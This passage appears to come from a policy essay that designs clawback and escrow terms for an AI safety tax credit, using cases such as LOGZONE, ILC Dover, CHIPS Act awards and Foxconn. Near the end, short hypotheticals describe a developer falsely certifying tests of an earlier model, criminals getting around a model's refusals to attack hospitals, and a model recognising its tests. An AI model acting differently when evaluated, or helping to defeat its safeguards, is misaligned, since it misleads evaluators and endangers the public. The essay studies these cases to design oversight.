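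Of those savings, $17.5 billion came from one group of cases, in which hospitals had manipulated the extra payments Medicare makes for unusually expensive patients. The other three groups saved about $1.4 billion, compared with settlements of nearly $1 billion, and in one of them, over the marketing of Botox, spending did not fall. All four groups were among the largest successful cases, so a typical lawsuit probably deters less. The study is still good evidence that lawsuits can change the behaviour of firms with buildings, customers and future business to protect.

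### Contractors who certified their own security

The government's cybersecurity cases are closer to AI safety. A defence contractor has to take a long list of security measures, and officials can't tell from outside whether it does. Some contractors must score their own compliance on a scale from −203 to 110.

LOGZONE, a small navy contractor in Alabama, reported a perfect score of 110 for itself, but government assessors scored it at −170, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. The company had received $682,193 under its contracts. *Not So Perfect* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that half of the $507,144 settlement was restitution, so LOGZONE paid double damages rather than the triple damages it risked at trial.

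Under the formula, double repayment requires a detection rate of 50% instead of 33% to deter cheating. The settlement was also smaller than the amount LOGZONE received, because the government counted only part of that amount as its loss. Counting only part is reasonable when a contractor has supplied other useful services. A safety credit buys only the safety work, so the law should treat the whole credit as the loss.

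The announcement mentioned no whistleblower, and the government's own assessment had exposed the false score. In a larger case, the spacesuit maker ILC Dover agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that it ignored security requirements between 2018 and 2024. *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026) reports that the company's former director of cybersecurity will receive $2.35 million for bringing the case. ILC Dover's new owner, Ingersoll Rand, said it had inherited the problem and fixed it within months, and settled without admitting liability.

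Selling a business does not necessarily cancel what it owes. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, describes an $8.4 million settlement in May 2025 in which the buyer of a contractor's cybersecurity business became liable for conduct before the sale. Such liability would be useful in AI, where large companies often buy small ones.

Some of the sums are small. Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026). For a supplier of that size, the publicity and risk to future contracts probably matter more than the payment.

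### The carbon credit that nobody cross-checked

The False Claims Act excludes claims made under the tax code, so a safety tax credit would need its own rules. *Using the False Claims Act to Remedy Tax-Expenditure Fraud* (Ayres and McGuire, 2016) argues that the act may still help against some tax-credit fraud. The IRS rewards whistleblowers, but they can't bring the case themselves if the agency doesn't act.

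A tax credit for storing carbon dioxide underground shows what can happen when a tax office has to enforce a technical condition. To qualify, a company needed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to approve its plan for monitoring the storage site. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (2020) found that companies had claimed just over $1 billion for the years 2010 to 2019. Ten companies claimed 99.9% of that amount, including $893.9 million (87% of the total) while they had no approved plan.

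The EPA published every approved plan on its website, so an official could have checked the ten names in an afternoon. But no rule or agreement required the IRS to tell the EPA about the claims, and the IRS did not suggest in its instructions that examiners contact the EPA. By early 2020 the IRS had disallowed about $531 million, or 59% of the improper claims. The other $363 million was still outstanding.

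Some of the companies may well have stored the gas, but they lacked the monitoring that would have shown whether it stayed underground. A safety credit would divide the work in the same way: the IRS would handle the money and some other body would judge the research. The law should make the IRS match each claim to a valid certificate before it pays. That would stop firms from claiming without a certificate, though it would not show whether a certificate was true.

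### Chip factories and the rescue of Intel

The CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, combines clawbacks with a holdback like China's mileage rule. The Commerce Department pays a company after it proves that it has reached a milestone, such as installing equipment. A company that misses a milestone's due date loses that payment. If it has not finished the project by a set "clawback date", the department may also demand back what it has already paid. By April 2026 the department had paid out $13.1 billion of about $31.5 billion, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO.

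Other clawbacks protect national security. Award terms from NIST, which runs the programme, require the department to recover the full award if a company knowingly does certain sensitive research with a "foreign entity of concern". Another condition restricts expansion in countries such as China, and a rule from NIST (2023) sets out how companies must report a breach of either.

The government does not seem to have used any of these clawbacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) found no award that the government had publicly withdrawn or reduced by July 2026. This may be because no company had broken the terms. GAO found that companies had met every required milestone on time.

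However, companies can renegotiate due dates. One agreed new dates with the department for two projects, including the clawback dates, and now expects to finish both two years later than planned. The government relaxed Intel's terms much further in August 2025. It took a 9.9% stake in the company, cancelled the milestones that Intel had not yet reached and agreed to pay it $5.7 billion promptly. The government had been paying Intel for working factories, but the projects now count as complete once Intel has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, the full amount of its award.

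Intel's finance chief said the deal was meant to discourage Intel from selling its manufacturing business. The government may have been right to put this goal ahead of the milestones, and it received shares in return. But it would now find it awkward to punish Intel, because it partly owns the company and wants to keep it in business. A government that relied on one AI developer for its defence systems would have a similar problem.

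### What Wisconsin did not have to pay

Wisconsin avoided a large loss on a factory by waiting to pay. In 2017 the state promised the Taiwanese electronics maker Foxconn up to $2.85 billion in tax credits for a project that was supposed to create 13,000 jobs. Foxconn could collect only after creating jobs and investing in the state.

Foxconn's contract required at least 520 eligible jobs by the end of 2019. The company claimed 550, but the state's development agency counted 281 and refused to pay. In 2021 the two sides agreed on a much smaller deal, worth up to $80 million for 1,454 jobs. The maximum subsidy per job fell from about $219,000 to $55,000.

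Local governments had less protection because they had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on land, roads and water pipes for the huge factory that Foxconn had promised, and could no longer withhold that money. Foxconn had guaranteed them a minimum level of property tax, which limited their losses.

### Should the state pay first or check first?

Under a clawback, the state carries the risk that a firm will cheat, go bankrupt or become too important to punish. A holdback makes the firm spend its own money first and carry the risk that officials will be slow or change their minds. GAO reports such a reversal at the Commerce Department, which cancelled semiconductor research awards representing $7.8 billion of an $11 billion budget as it revised the programme to fit a new administration's priorities.

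Withholding payment does not deter cheating by itself. Suppose officials refuse a false claim with probability q but impose no fine. The firm expects to gain (1 − q)S − g, so if the cost of faking, g, is a tenth of S, officials must catch 90% of false claims to make cheating unprofitable. A clawback without a fine has the same weakness. But with a holdback, the state never has to collect the money, and the firm has to prove it earned the payment.

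Those advantages were large in the ambulance case. In 2014 Medicare began to require proof that patients needed an ambulance before it paid for their regular rides. Eliason and colleagues found that rides fell by 68% where the rule applied, with no sign of harm to patients. Leder-Luis found that criminal cases reduced rides by about 20% and civil cases had no effect. A typical fraudulent company had collected about $5.4 million from Medicare and could expect to lose only about $72,000 through the courts. Many of these companies owned little besides an ambulance and could close when a court ordered them to pay.

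Medicare's rule saved more than $300 million in eight states in its first two years, and officials estimated the cost of applying it nationwide at only about $29 million a year after the first year. The rule was also easier to enforce in court, because it is simpler to prove that a company failed to file a form than that a patient could have walked.

AI developers include both kinds of firm. A frontier developer with large revenues resembles a hospital chain, since it can pay triple damages and would not close to avoid them. A start-up that has spent its investors' money is more like the ambulance companies, because a court would struggle to collect from it. A clawback may therefore be enough for a rich developer that the state is willing to punish. A start-up should have to prove its work before it gets most of the money, although start-ups are also the firms that most need money early.

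Delay weakens both methods. ILC settled in 2026 over conduct that allegedly began in 2018. If a firm discounts future money at 10% a year, triple repayment after eight years costs it only 1.4 times S in present value, and the detection rate needed to deter cheating rises from 33% to 71%. Evidence also disappears, as Chinese officials found when they asked Chery for old receipts.

A holdback costs the honest firm money because the credit arrives late. At the same 10% discount rate, a $10 million credit that arrives five years late is worth $6.2 million to the firm when it does the work, or $4 million if the firm is a start-up that has to pay 20% for capital. The CHIPS Act had some similar trouble when the chipmaker TSMC cited uncertainty about federal funding as one reason for delaying its second Arizona factory. A holdback therefore needs a deadline for the state as well as for the firm.

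### A clause for an AI safety credit

A law creating a safety tax credit could include the following terms. The time limits and the whistleblower's share come from the False Claims Act.

1. Before the work starts, the developer and the Treasury agree how to separate safety research from other research.
2. When an evaluator appointed by the state has confirmed the work, the Treasury pays half the credit. It puts the other half in escrow, an account controlled by a neutral third party, for two years.
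3. The clawback applies if a statement in the claim or the safety certificate was materially false and the developer knew it or recklessly avoided finding out. It also applies if the developer later discovers an error and does not report it within 30 days.
4. The developer then owes three times the whole credit, including any money still in escrow, and cannot claim again for five years. A buyer of the company takes on the debt.
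5. For an honest mistake, the developer repays the credit with interest.
6. The Treasury can bring a case within six years of the claim, or within three years of learning the facts if that is later, but never after ten years.
7. A whistleblower receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered, including money from escrow, and may sue if the Treasury does not.
8. The Treasury releases the escrow on time unless it publishes a reason for the delay. Only Congress can waive a repayment.

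The first term addresses relabelling. Without an agreed method, a court might well see an inflated claim as an honest disagreement, and the lab would only have to repay. But if the lab had agreed to a method in advance and then used another, its claim would be false. The last term would make a deal like Intel's harder, though Congress might be just as reluctant to punish an important company.

Suppose a developer receives a $10 million credit for testing whether its new model would help someone build a biological weapon. It certifies that the evaluators tested the version it released, knowing they tested an earlier, more cautious one. An engineer reports this 18 months later. The developer owes $30 million, of which $5 million is still in escrow, so it must pay another $25 million. It had received only $5 million in cash, so it ends up $20 million worse off than if it had never claimed the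 credit. If the engineer gets 20% of the $30 million, the reward is $6 million.

That might persuade many engineers, but a senior researcher could own company shares worth more. The reward would also be much smaller if the company had used the false certificate to get a licence instead of money. A 20% share of SB 53's maximum fine, for example, would be $200,000. A state that wanted whistleblowers to report false safety claims in general would need a reward that did not depend on how much money the state had lost.

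The clause works less well against a start-up with few assets. If the start-up had spent its $5 million and had $1 million left, the Treasury would keep the escrow and collect that $1 million, but the start-up would still have gained $4 million despite being caught. For such companies, the Treasury should hold the whole credit in escrow or require an investor or bank to guarantee the repayment.

Suppose the evaluators test the right version properly and the developer reports the results honestly. Fourteen months later, criminals get around the model's refusals and use it to shut down several hospitals. Every statement in the certificate was true, so the developer owes nothing and keeps the credit.

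Many people would find that hard to accept, and Eyal and Arbel's proposal would take the credit back after a significant safety failure. The state would not have to prove what the developer knew, but the rule would give the developer very little reason to be more careful. If extra precautions cut the chance of such a failure from 2% to 1%, they would save the developer an expected $100,000 in lost credits, or $300,000 under triple repayment. Few labs would postpone a release to save that much. The rule would give the developer another reason to hide a failure or to deny that its model had caused it.

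A better response would be to freeze the escrow and re-examine the certificate. If investigators found that the developer had noticed its model recognising the tests and said nothing, the certificate would have been recklessly misleading, and the developer would owe triple. Otherwise, the Treasury should release the money, and the hospitals and their patients could still sue the developer under ordinary liability law.

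The clawback does not repair the damage in either case. Triple repayment of a $10 million credit would cover at most 3% of a $1 billion loss, and the developer might be bankrupt by then. Repayment also would not help the people who died. To prevent the attack on the hospitals, someone with the power to delay the release would have had to find the flaw beforehand.
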